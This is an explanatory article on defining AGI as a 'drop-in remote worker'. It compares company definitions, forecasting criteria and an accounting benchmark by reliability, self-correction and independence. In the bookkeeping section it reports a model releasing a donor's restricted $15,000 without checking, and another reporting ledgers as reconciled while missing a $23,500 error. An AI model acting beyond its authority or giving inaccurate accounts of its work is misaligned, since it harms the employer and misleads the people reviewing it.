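# AGI defined as a drop-in remote worker, and how much autonomy the definition assumes

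## What a drop-in remote worker is and where the idea came from

A drop-in remote worker is an AI that can take over a job done entirely by computer, working much as a newly hired remote employee would. The employer gives it an email address, logins for the firm's software and access to company documents, explains the job, and leaves it to work. Some AI researchers and executives would count such an AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning. *AGI*, a brief from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives the more usual definition: a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. The drop-in definition depends instead on whether an employer would hire the AI.

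In 2022, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described AGI as able to do "anything that you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing" from behind a computer, including learning to be a doctor or a competent programmer, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*. The best-known and fullest account of the idea came in June 2024, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The phrase "drop-in remote workers" has since entered policy debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, uses it for what some researchers expect advanced AI to become.

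### Aschenbrenner's account

Most of the chapter extrapolates trends. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms added a similar gain. If both trends continued to the end of 2027, effective computing power would grow roughly 100,000-fold over four years. Aschenbrenner also expected progress from "unhobbling", which means removing handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. In his argument, unhobbling should turn a chatbot into a drop-in remote worker once developers supply three missing ingredients.

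Onboarding means teaching a new worker, human or AI, what they must know about the company and how it works to do the job. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a bright recruit five minutes into the first day, who has not read the company's documents or old messages, met the team or looked at the code. A month later, the same recruit is quite useful. He thought developers might onboard a model in a similar way, for example by letting it take in a very large amount of company text at once.

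The next is the ability to work on a task for a long time without losing track of it. Models in 2024 mostly answered questions and did short tasks, while useful mental work often takes days or months. Aschenbrenner estimated the gap by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute and works 40 hours a week. At that rate, a working week is 240,000 tokens, and several months is a few million. GPT-4 could reason coherently for hundreds of tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thinking, before it got stuck or went off track. For longer work, a model would need to plan, search among possible solutions and catch its own errors. Aschenbrenner guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might be enough to teach these skills.

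The last ability a drop-in remote worker needs is to use a computer as a person does. Aschenbrenner compared the ChatGPT of 2024 to a person shut in a box who can communicate only by text. A remote worker, by contrast, joins video calls, looks things up, writes emails, reads shared documents and uses the company's programs.

With all of these in place, Aschenbrenner expected an agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or email. It would join a company, go through onboarding "like a new human hire", message its colleagues, and work alone to complete big projects that would take a person weeks.

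Aschenbrenner equated this agent with AGI but used two different standards for AGI. The first is that it can automate "basically all cognitive jobs", which the chapter explains as all jobs that people could do remotely. The second, given a few paragraphs later, is that it can "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". An AI could meet the second standard and still be unable to run a payroll or handle an insurance claim. Aschenbrenner predicted that automated researchers would soon remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything else. If that prediction is wrong, the two milestones could be years apart. Both standards concern what an AI is able to do, and Aschenbrenner allowed that regulation or social choices could slow its actual use in fields such as medicine and law.

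Aschenbrenner's chapter is also inconsistent about how independently the AI works. In one place he describes models that can "work beside us as coworkers", and in another, "drop-in remote worker replacements". A coworker may have colleagues who check the work, but if an AI fully automates a job, nobody remains in that job to check it.

Aschenbrenner said almost nothing about how often the agent has to be right. He specified that it could work alone for weeks, but gave no success rate. Evaluators now combine the two in a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it, that an AI completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. Two months after the manuscript appeared, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that being "mostly reliable" is not enough, because a research AI that sometimes invents a result and then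 builds on it will soon produce nothing usable. Kannegieter also noted that the word "hallucination", the usual term for such inventions, occurs only once in the manuscript's 165 pages. Kannegieter's claim that language models cannot reason has held up poorly, but the definition still lacks a success rate.

### Why the boundary is remote work

Defining AGI as a drop-in remote worker leaves out robotics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defines remote work in *consequences of automating remote work* as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. The definition excludes physical work because general-purpose robotics has lagged behind AI for language and images, so AI may automate much office work well before it can clean an ordinary house. Aschenbrenner likewise set robotics aside because it might take longer. Meeting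 a definition of AGI that included plumbing and nursing would depend on progress in machinery as well as in intelligence.

The other attraction is practical, because a company with remote employees already exchanges work with them through channels an AI can use, such as email, chat, shared folders and business software. It also has ways to give a newcomer access and judge the results without seeing the person. The worker is called "drop-in" because it could use these existing arrangements. Aschenbrenner expected less capable models to need a lot of tedious adaptation, with companies rebuilding their routines around them, whereas a drop-in worker would fit the routines they already had. This contrast led Aschenbrenner to predict a sudden jump in economic value.

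The word "entirely" excludes jobs that are only mostly remote. For example, a bookkeeper might work from home but drive to a client's shop each month to collect a box of paper receipts. An AI could do nearly all of that job and still not be a drop-in replacement.

### The remote bookkeeper

Suppose a small company hires a remote bookkeeper to close its accounts each month. The bookkeeper matches the bank statements against the ledger, enters missing bills, records costs the company has incurred but not yet paid, explains any differences from the budget and delivers the finished statements. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on this kind of work. Accounting experts built ten fictional companies, each frozen at the end of a month, and wrote 160 tasks about them. Nine leading models attempted every task eight times, using spreadsheets, email and accounting software.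 The bookkeeper's job shows why the three requirements combined in the phrase "drop-in remote worker" should be considered separately.

Reliability is the share of tasks of a given kind that an AI completes acceptably. In the July 2026 results, no model got more than 21.5% of tasks fully right at least once in eight attempts, and none got more than 2.6% fully right all eight times. The second figure is more relevant to an employer, because an owner who receives one set of accounts a month can't pick the best of eight. These rates probably understate how well AI would do on routine bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly.

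Scores have risen since. In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the accounting table in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, meeting 71.5% of the grading criteria. The best model in July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had met 56.4%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Mercor, which runs the test, now uses 100 tasks. A model can also meet most of the criteria without completing the task. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models still complete only a small share of tasks in full at the first try.

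Self-correction means that an AI notices and fixes its own mistakes without being told about them. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three strongest models in July. In seven, the model reached a correct result but later dropped or contradicted it. A bookkeeper catches such mistakes by checking the final statements against the working papers. Uncorrected mistakes matter more over time because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes a 2025 experiment on a year of real company accounts. The strongest models at the time were within about 1% of human accountants' balances after the first month, then drifted further from them.

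Independence is how little instruction, supervision and rescue an AI needs from people while it works. Benchek and colleagues tested part of this by giving models a short request, with no list of files or explanation of method, and having them find the seven or eight relevant documents among about 73. But the test left out every task that needs a person's involvement, so it didn't measure whether the models knew when to ask. In one failure, Claude Fable 5 mistook a program director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A careful human bookkeeper would have emailed first to check. Asking takes a minute of the owner's time, and an AI that asks at the right moments ends up needing less supervision than one that guesses. *FinBalance* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an AI knows when to ask. It includes 230 sets of accounting documents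 with planted contradictions, which the AI should flag instead of inventing a balance sheet.

An AI can meet any of these requirements and fail another. A reliable but dependent AI might close the books correctly every month, but only after the owner spends an afternoon listing which files to use and how to treat each unusual item. Another might run the whole close from a one-line request but get one month in four wrong. A third might rarely make mistakes but never check its earlier work, so an invoice misposted in January would still be distorting the accounts in December.

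Computer use seems to be the ingredient on Aschenbrenner's list that gives the strongest models the least trouble in this line of work. They had 91 tools for handling files, mail, code and accounts, and none of the 74 failures came from misusing one. Reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of failures, depending on the model. Typically, the model found the right documents but then applied the wrong accounting basis or relied on the wrong source.

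Breadth, speed and cost affect whether a company would want the AI, but how far the company can leave it alone depends on reliability, self-correction and independence. An AI that closes the books perfectly may be unable to handle tax, audit or accounts in several currencies, all of which Benchek and colleagues left out. It would replace this bookkeeper but few other accountants. Cost varies widely between models of similar skill. With a limit of $50 a task, Claude Fable 5 used about $32 per attempt and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 about $5, and their scores were within four percentage points of each other. Some definitions include conditions of this kind. Mantic's *in what year will we have agi*, a forecasting question built on the drop-in idea, excludes an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person.

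### Unattended and checked work

If the owner sends the AI's statements straight to the bank, the AI has done unattended work, meaning that people use the results without checking each one. If an accountant first reviews the statements and corrects or redoes them where needed, the AI has done checked work. The AI and its error rate may be the same in both cases. An AI that closes the books incorrectly one time in four is dangerous when unattended, but it may save a good deal of time when an accountant checks its work.

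Accounting products sold in 2026 illustrate the difference. Bacudo (2026), in *Pilot launches Meridian AI platform for month-end close*, describes Meridian, a platform from the bookkeeping company Pilot, as carrying out the month-end close from start to finish. It resembles a drop-in bookkeeper, except that it delivers "review-ready" statements, which staff at accounting firms then review. *The Work Between the Systems* (Riccoboni, 2026) also recommends that accountants have a reviewer and a record for AI work in the close. Benchek and colleagues similarly concluded from their tests that an agent that is usually but not reliably right "cannot yet close the books unsupervised".

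Checking a model's work takes effort, and how much depends on how visible the errors are. In one of the test's sample tasks, Muse Spark 1.1 had to review the costs that a law firm had advanced to its clients. It reported that the two ledgers agreed at zero and corrected a labeling error worth $2,950. But the firm had booked $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense instead of an advance, and the model never opened the document that showed this. A reviewer who read only the final answer would have approved it. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to go back to the bills, which is a large part of the original job.

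Employers check people's work too, and they usually look closely at the first few times a new bookkeeper closes the books. By comparison with an employee, then, an AI can still be reviewed, as long as it needs no more review than a competent person in the same post. That amount varies by post and shrinks as trust grows. Someone who judges by how the AI joins the company can reach a much earlier date for AGI. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Daniel Miessler was 85% sure that Anthropic's product Claude Tag had met the best definition of AGI, because a company can install it and treat it like a knowledge worker. A company can do that and still have an accountant read every set of accounts before they go out.

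## How AI companies and their leaders define the milestone

Like Miessler, the companies that build AI models choose their own tests for AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on how AGI was defined, and OpenAI now plans its research around two milestones of its own. Most of the companies' definitions describe something close to a remote worker, but they differ in how much human help the worker may have, and none includes a success rate.

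### The OpenAI Charter

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nearly every word of this definition is open to interpretation.

OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" but doesn't specify how autonomous. An AI that closed a company's books for a year with no instructions would surely qualify, and one that needed a new prompt every ten minutes would not, but the Charter gives no way to classify the many systems in between. The requirement that AGI "outperform humans" is sensible in that people make mistakes too, but OpenAI doesn't specify which people. An AI bookkeeper might have to beat the average bookkeeper, the best in the country, or the one a small company can afford. It might also be better than them in some ways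 and worse in others. If it closes the books in twenty minutes for a few dollars but makes a serious error every fifth month, it is faster and cheaper than a human bookkeeper but may well be less accurate.

The Charter's definition covers all kinds of economically valuable work, including nursing, cooking and building, so an AI that took over every remote job might still fall short, depending on how much of the economy's work people do at a computer. In another respect the Charter's bar is lower, because "most" lets an AI fail at a large minority of the work, whereas Aschenbrenner required "basically all cognitive jobs". One could count a majority of the work by jobs, hours or wages, and a count by wages would give more weight to lawyers and programmers than a count by hours. Because the Charter refers to "systems" in the plural, a collection of specialist AIs, each better than people at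 one occupation, seems to meet the definition even if none of them could change jobs.

The definition does not explicitly require the AI to correct its own mistakes. A reader can infer this requirement, since an AI that relies on people to find its mistakes is hardly autonomous, but cannot infer how many mistakes the AI may miss.

These gaps affect a promise OpenAI made in the same document. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Estimating that chance requires knowing what would count as success, and the company left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

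OpenAI has also used other wordings. In *The OpenAI Mission*, two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems". This wording may assume less autonomy, since many automated machines have a human operator. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". That definition doesn't mention work or autonomy, so a model that only answered questions could meet it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in terms of AGI without defining the term.

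Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both main versions of the definition in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argued that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter than humans" does not specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. Her point about value is weaker against the drop-in definition, because an employer who pays for a job has already decided that it is worth something. Her questions about conditions and tools still apply to the drop-in worker.

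### Powerful AI and the virtual collaborator

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI, which he considers imprecise and loaded with science fiction. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he used the term "powerful AI" instead. By his description, such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing. It could use everything available to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developers could run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

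The property of powerful AI that most resembles a remote worker is its independence. A person can give it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it does the work "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary". This description is more exact than "highly autonomous" because it specifies how long tasks can take and treats asking questions as part of good work. By this standard, Claude Fable 5's mistake with the donor's restricted money was partly that it didn't ask for clarification.

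Amodei didn't say how many questions the AI could ask, and he gave no acceptable error rate. He wanted it to be more skilled than the most capable people, which suggests that errors would be rare, but brilliant people still make careless mistakes, and so do models. The reader must also infer self-correction from the length of the tasks, since work lasting several weeks would go badly wrong if the AI never noticed its own errors.

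Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires far more intelligence than most employers need. Reconciling a small company's bank statements, for example, doesn't take a Nobel laureate. An AI could be a good drop-in bookkeeper long before it met the definition. It could also make scientific discoveries and still be unfit to handle the accounts unsupervised. In March 2025, Anthropic repeated most of Amodei's criteria in its recommendations to the White House and said it expected such systems by late 2026 or early 2027.

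Anthropic has a more modest aim for its products. In interviews at Davos in January 2025, Amodei described a "virtual collaborator" that would take on an assignment, write and test code, draft documents, message colleagues and occasionally check in with the person who assigned the work. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models that May, it called them a large step toward such a collaborator, citing their ability to stay focused on longer projects. The collaborator should be able to do almost anything a person can do on a screen. But the check-ins imply that a human colleague stays involved, so an AI could fit the description even if a person checked all its work. Anthropic set no level of reliability at which the collaborator would be finished, and a product goal doesn't need one, because each model only has to come closer than the last.

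### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

OpenAI has turned to narrower goals with dates. Asked during an October 2025 livestream when AGI would happen, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process over a number of years, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The company expected its models to work like research interns within a year and aimed for "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

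OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on September 6, defines an AI research intern as an AI that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building one. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that Altman repeated the claim at a developer conference later that month.

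This milestone is much more specific than the Charter's, because it has a field, a task length and a deadline. But it sets no success rate for tasks lasting "a few days", so it is only half of a time horizon. OpenAI also judged its own work. It used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had done what researchers asked, left out cases with uncertain outcomes, and called its measurement efforts preliminary. Success rates generally rose between January and July, though agents still needed substantial human steering on longer tasks. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the evaluation because the tasks came from OpenAI's own researchers.

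Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July 2026 that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. His comparison applies the drop-in idea to a single job, with the person who would supervise the intern as the judge. It is one employee's opinion of his own company's product, and he might still prefer an intern for some tasks.

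OpenAI says the automated researcher should "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment" (getting AI to follow human intentions and values). An intern and a researcher would both answer to people, and the main difference is how closely they are supervised. The intern's manager might tell it to train a small model with five different settings and report which one learns fastest. The researcher's manager might ask for a cheaper way to train the model, then leave it to think of ideas, choose experiments, abandon the failures and come back with a result. On the 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the researcher as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Its projects would be longer, but an intern that already handles several days of work could also take on longer assignments, and it would still be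 an intern if someone had to define each one.

At the intern stage, people still make many of the decisions. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

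OpenAI does not intend its planned 2028 AI researcher to work unsupervised. TechRadar summarized the goal as "fully independent researchers", which goes beyond the company's current wording. OpenAI wrote that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capability, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. TechRadar also reported that, in a separate note, Altman and Pachocki estimated that AI would do a significant portion of OpenAI's research by March 2028, in addition to the company's own researchers. That is close to Aschenbrenner's narrower standard, an AI that can fully do an AI researcher's work, except that human colleagues and a supervisor remain. It also covers only one occupation.

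### The "AGI era" statements of 2026

In August 2026 Altman again gave a date for AGI, when Heath interviewed OpenAI's leaders for Time magazine (*Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, 2026). According to the summary of the interview in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), he expected that by the end of the year the company would have an internal system that it would call AGI. This is a weak test, because nobody outside the company can try an internal system and OpenAI itself would decide what to call it. Altman's reasons for optimism also had little to do with doing a job. He expected Astra, OpenAI's next model, to be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and he called this "a very AGI-like thing".

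At about the same time, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*, Information Age reported. The two views are consistent if he thinks the label will soon apply and little will depend on it. In December 2024, Heath, then writing for The Verge, quoted a similar guess from Altman that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less".

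OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account of the briefing, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

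Brockman particularly emphasized computer use. He told reporters that Astra can "zip through spreadsheets", complete forms and navigate websites, often faster than any person could (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he likened this ability to a universal connector. Until recently, programmers had to connect an AI to each piece of software separately, and the AI couldn't use software that lacked a suitable interface. An AI that works from the screen can use any software the firm already has.

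This is real progress toward a drop-in worker, but only in what the system can access. None of the accounting failures that Benchek and colleagues classified came from trouble with tools. Axios noted that it was still unclear how well Astra could do advanced real-world work without critical errors. One of OpenAI's examples was a draft tax return, which someone would normally read before it is filed.

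Brockman also told Stratechery that human judgment, oversight and control are critical "to maintain forever". This can be consistent with the Charter, because an autonomous employee still has a manager. But if a person must approve each result, the AI's work still depends on human checks, however capable it becomes. Brockman did not say how closely people should oversee the AI.

Reactions to Astra varied with the test people had in mind. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was confident that people would find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. OpenAI had pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Forlini reports that Astra scored 99.9% with an elaborate set of supporting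 tools and 66% with the standard set, a gap that shows why Johnson's question about tools matters. Neither score is much evidence that the model could run a payroll for a year. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra meaningful progress but was "not claiming that it is AGI".

In early December, Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be more intelligent than anything else known to exist and able to discover new science, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). An employer would also want to know whether such a model catches its own routine errors, such as entering the same invoice twice.

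### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Deals made in 2023 gave Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, exclusive rights until OpenAI officially declared that it had achieved AGI, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’*. For several years, this gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profits.

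This test has an advantage over the Charter because accountants can measure profits, but profits have little to do with autonomy. A model could earn $100 billion by helping a billion people with work they check and correct themselves. An AI able to replace any remote employee might earn much less if competitors sold equally good products at low prices. Profits also come only after customers have bought the product and reorganized their work around it, so an AI could meet the contract's definition of AGI years after it gains the capability.

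In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI, which had the most to gain from a declaration, would no longer make the final decision, but the companies published no test for the experts to apply.

By September 2026 AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract, as Brockman told reporters at the Astra briefing. Declaring AGI in 2024 could have started a dispute over some of the most valuable rights in the industry, but by 2026 it mainly produced headlines.

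### Whether a company can declare success at will

Siegler concluded that Brockman was simply using AGI as a marketing term, with no downside for OpenAI. Statements by the company's leaders give this some support. Anyone with several definitions can favor whichever one the newest model comes closest to meeting. Around Astra's launch, Altman pointed to invention and Brockman to computer use, and neither measures how much work the model does better than people. Altman also told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then had to clarify a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to The Verge's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

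OpenAI's own timetable casts some doubt on Brockman's claim. Three days after he welcomed reporters to the AGI era, the company published a post that still listed an automated AI researcher, even a supervised one, as a goal for March 2028. The claim and the timetable can both be true, because the Charter requires AGI to outperform people only at "most" valuable work, and AI research might be an exception. But a reader applying the Charter's definition would expect a list of the occupations in which Astra already outperforms people, and a puzzle score and a spreadsheet demonstration are poor substitutes for one.

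This criticism is weaker against the goals that have dates. OpenAI set a deadline for its AI research intern eleven months in advance and would have been embarrassed to miss it. In March 2028, people will be able to ask whether an AI is carrying research projects from idea to result, even if they have to rely on OpenAI for much of the answer.

Brockman answers the charge by saying that capability arrives gradually. He told reporters that AGI came in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had originally predicted. He told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had imagined a moment everyone would recognize, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

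Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that it was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They treat generality as separate from skill, so the first large language models counted as general even though they weren't very good. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who adopted the term before companies did, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". He has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself.

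Gradual progress is a good reason not to expect a single date for AGI, but it doesn't excuse developers for not publishing measurements. A developer could report every few months what share of month-end closes its model gets right without help, how many of its own mistakes the model catches, and how often a person has to step in. Readers could then decide for themselves what level of performance counts as AGI. Google DeepMind's levels of autonomy are one attempt at a graded scale. Vague wording gives a company a lot of freedom over when to announce AGI. The drop-in definition gives it less, provided that employers do the judging, because an owner who still has to correct the accounts every month will know that the AI has not replaced the bookkeeper.

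The table compares the formulations, with "implied" for a requirement that follows from the wording without appearing in it.

| Formulation | Reliability | Self-correction | Independence | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Better than humans, no rate | Implied | "Highly autonomous", no amount | Most economically valuable work, including physical work |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Better than the most capable people, no rate | Implied | Tasks of up to weeks, with questions when needed | Nearly all work done through a computer |
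| Anthropic's virtual collaborator | Not stated | Not stated | Works alone between check-ins | Work done on a screen |
| OpenAI's research intern | Not stated | Not stated | Human direction, tasks of up to a few days | Well-defined AI research tasks |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Not stated | Implied | Human supervision, larger projects | AI research |
| Microsoft's reported profit test | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Anything that can earn $100 billion in profits |

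## What forecasting questions about AGI actually require

A company can announce AGI without defining the term, but forecasters need to know what will count as a right answer. Forecasting questions therefore have resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether they have come true. Metaculus, a site that collects probability estimates from volunteers and combines them, runs several questions about AGI. Manifold, a prediction market where people bet mostly with play money, has one about the drop-in remote worker.

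### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus's easier question is about "weakly general AI", which must meet four conditions that a typical college-educated person could meet easily. The AI must reliably pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, in which judges exchange messages with people and a machine and try to tell them apart. It must handle Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, from less than 100 hours of play.

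Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the video game. The criteria require a single system to do all four, though newer models can presumably do what their predecessors did. In October 2026 the median estimate on Metaculus was still September 2027. The arrival date of "weakly general AI" may now depend mostly on when somebody gets a suitable model to meet the video game criterion.

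Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* has stricter criteria, which Manifold's market of the same name copies. The AI must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try hard to expose it. Given robotic hardware and readable instructions, it must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. It must also solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, on the first attempt.

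Although the criteria use the word "reliably" for the conversation, a single demonstration is enough for both the conversation and the car. The exams and programming exercises measure repeated success, but each item is short. The criteria used to require at least 75% in every exam subject as well as a minimum average, but by March 2026 only the average remained, as the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows. An AI could now score zero in professional accounting, one of the 57 subjects, and still average just over 90% if it scored 92% in each of the others.

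Metaculus can settle the question in three ways. Somebody can demonstrate a system that does everything on the list, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can vote that one exists, or the developers can make a "confident credible statement" that their system can do it all. Accepting a developer's word gives companies some of the freedom they have when they define AGI themselves, but they would have to vouch for four specific abilities.

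### Barnett's long Turing test

The forecaster Matthew Barnett used conversation as the only test of AGI. His question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) follows a public wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He later wrote what he considered a more thorough and clearer definition of AGI in the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means at least two hours, and "informed" means that the judges and the human participants all have expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to find the machine while the human participants do their best to prove they are human.

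The pass mark is lenient, though the test sounds severe. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five humans and one AI, this means at least half of the judges must pick a human as the most likely machine. A judge guessing at random would do that five times in six. The AI could therefore pass even if half of the judges identified it correctly, which is three times the rate expected from chance.

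One published test is enough to resolve the Metaculus question, provided that the site's administrators think it was well designed and fair. The AI has to keep up its performance for two hours, and cost doesn't matter.

### Passing the tests without being able to do the job

Suppose an AI meets all the "general AI" criteria and a small company hires it as a remote bookkeeper. It has held one convincing conversation, built one model car, and done well on exam questions and short programming tasks. None of this shows that it can remember in December how it treated a bill in January, or that it would email the owner before releasing a donor's restricted money. Building the car was probably the longest task, but the instructions set out the steps, whereas a bookkeeper has to work out which documents matter and notice when one is missing.

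The criteria also allow extensive human help beforehand. The AI must assemble the car autonomously, but its engineers could spend months preparing for that one attempt and discard any number of failures. They could also train the system specifically for the four tests. The requirement that the system be "unified" means it must be able to, for example, explain its answers and describe its progress on the car, which mainly rules out a bundle of separate programs. The criteria don't require anyone to report what the system costs to run, so it could meet every condition and still be too expensive for any employer to use.

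An AI could also be an excellent employee and still fail the Metaculus tests. It might be unable to control a robot, which a bookkeeper doesn't need to do. It might refuse to pretend to be human, or the judges might spot it because it answers too quickly or knows too much. In the comments on Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, one trader objected that an AI aligned with human values would not fool people about what it is. The market's creator, who trades as dreev, suggested asking the human participants to play artificial versions of themselves, so that admitting to being a machine would not identify the AI.

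Traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* raised another objection, which that repair would not address. The more the judges know about the quirks of AI models, the more they can rely on trick questions that catch machines but have little to do with ability, and that some humans would fail too. Barnett's requirement for expert judges therefore makes it harder for a weak AI to pass by charming them, but also makes a capable one more likely to fail over an irrelevant quirk.

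### The employer's choice on Manifold

Dreev built the Manifold market on Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker partly to avoid such technicalities. An early wording, which appears on Mantic, required the AI to pass a long Turing test. After the objections, dreev made passing the test neither necessary nor sufficient. Dreev reasoned that an AI could stay coherent through a few hours of conversation and still be unable to plan and solve problems over days, weeks or months as people do.

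The main condition is now that anyone hiring a remote worker would prefer the AI. Legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for choosing a person don't count, and neither does an occasional need to do something in person. If a bank insists on a human signature, a company might keep its bookkeeper even though the AI does the work better, but that wouldn't affect how the market resolves. Dreev allowed two exceptions, since an employer might still get better work from a rare superstar at very high pay, or save money by hiring somebody barely literate. Between those extremes, the AI should offer the best combination of price and quality almost everywhere.

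Unusually, this market's definition includes cost and speed. A slower AI can qualify if it is cheap enough, and an expensive one can qualify if it is fast enough. Dreev would also accept an AI that the public can't use, but would lean toward disbelieving a company that claimed to have one without evidence.

An employer choosing between an AI and a human will weigh reliability, self-correction and independence, but the choice doesn't depend on a set level of any of them. An owner who has to correct the accounts each month will count that time against the AI, but may still prefer it. Suppose a human bookkeeper charges $500 a month, while an AI closes the books for $30 and an accountant spends two hours checking every page at $80 an hour. The AI then costs $190 in all, and the owner may well choose it. It is unclear whether that makes it a drop-in replacement for the bookkeeper.

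In the comments, one trader posted numerical criteria drafted by the AI model Claude 3.7, including a success rate of at least 90% in at least three fields of office work, with no more supervision than an average human in the same role needs. The criteria allowed a person to give the first instructions and review the finished work, so an AI could meet them even if someone checked its output. Dreev liked the list but preferred the simpler test of what employers would choose. That test left open how large a share of remote jobs the AI must win, and whether it must match a competent worker, an expert or a virtuoso. The market's description still includes a warning not to trade until somebody settles the definition, but many traders have ignored it.

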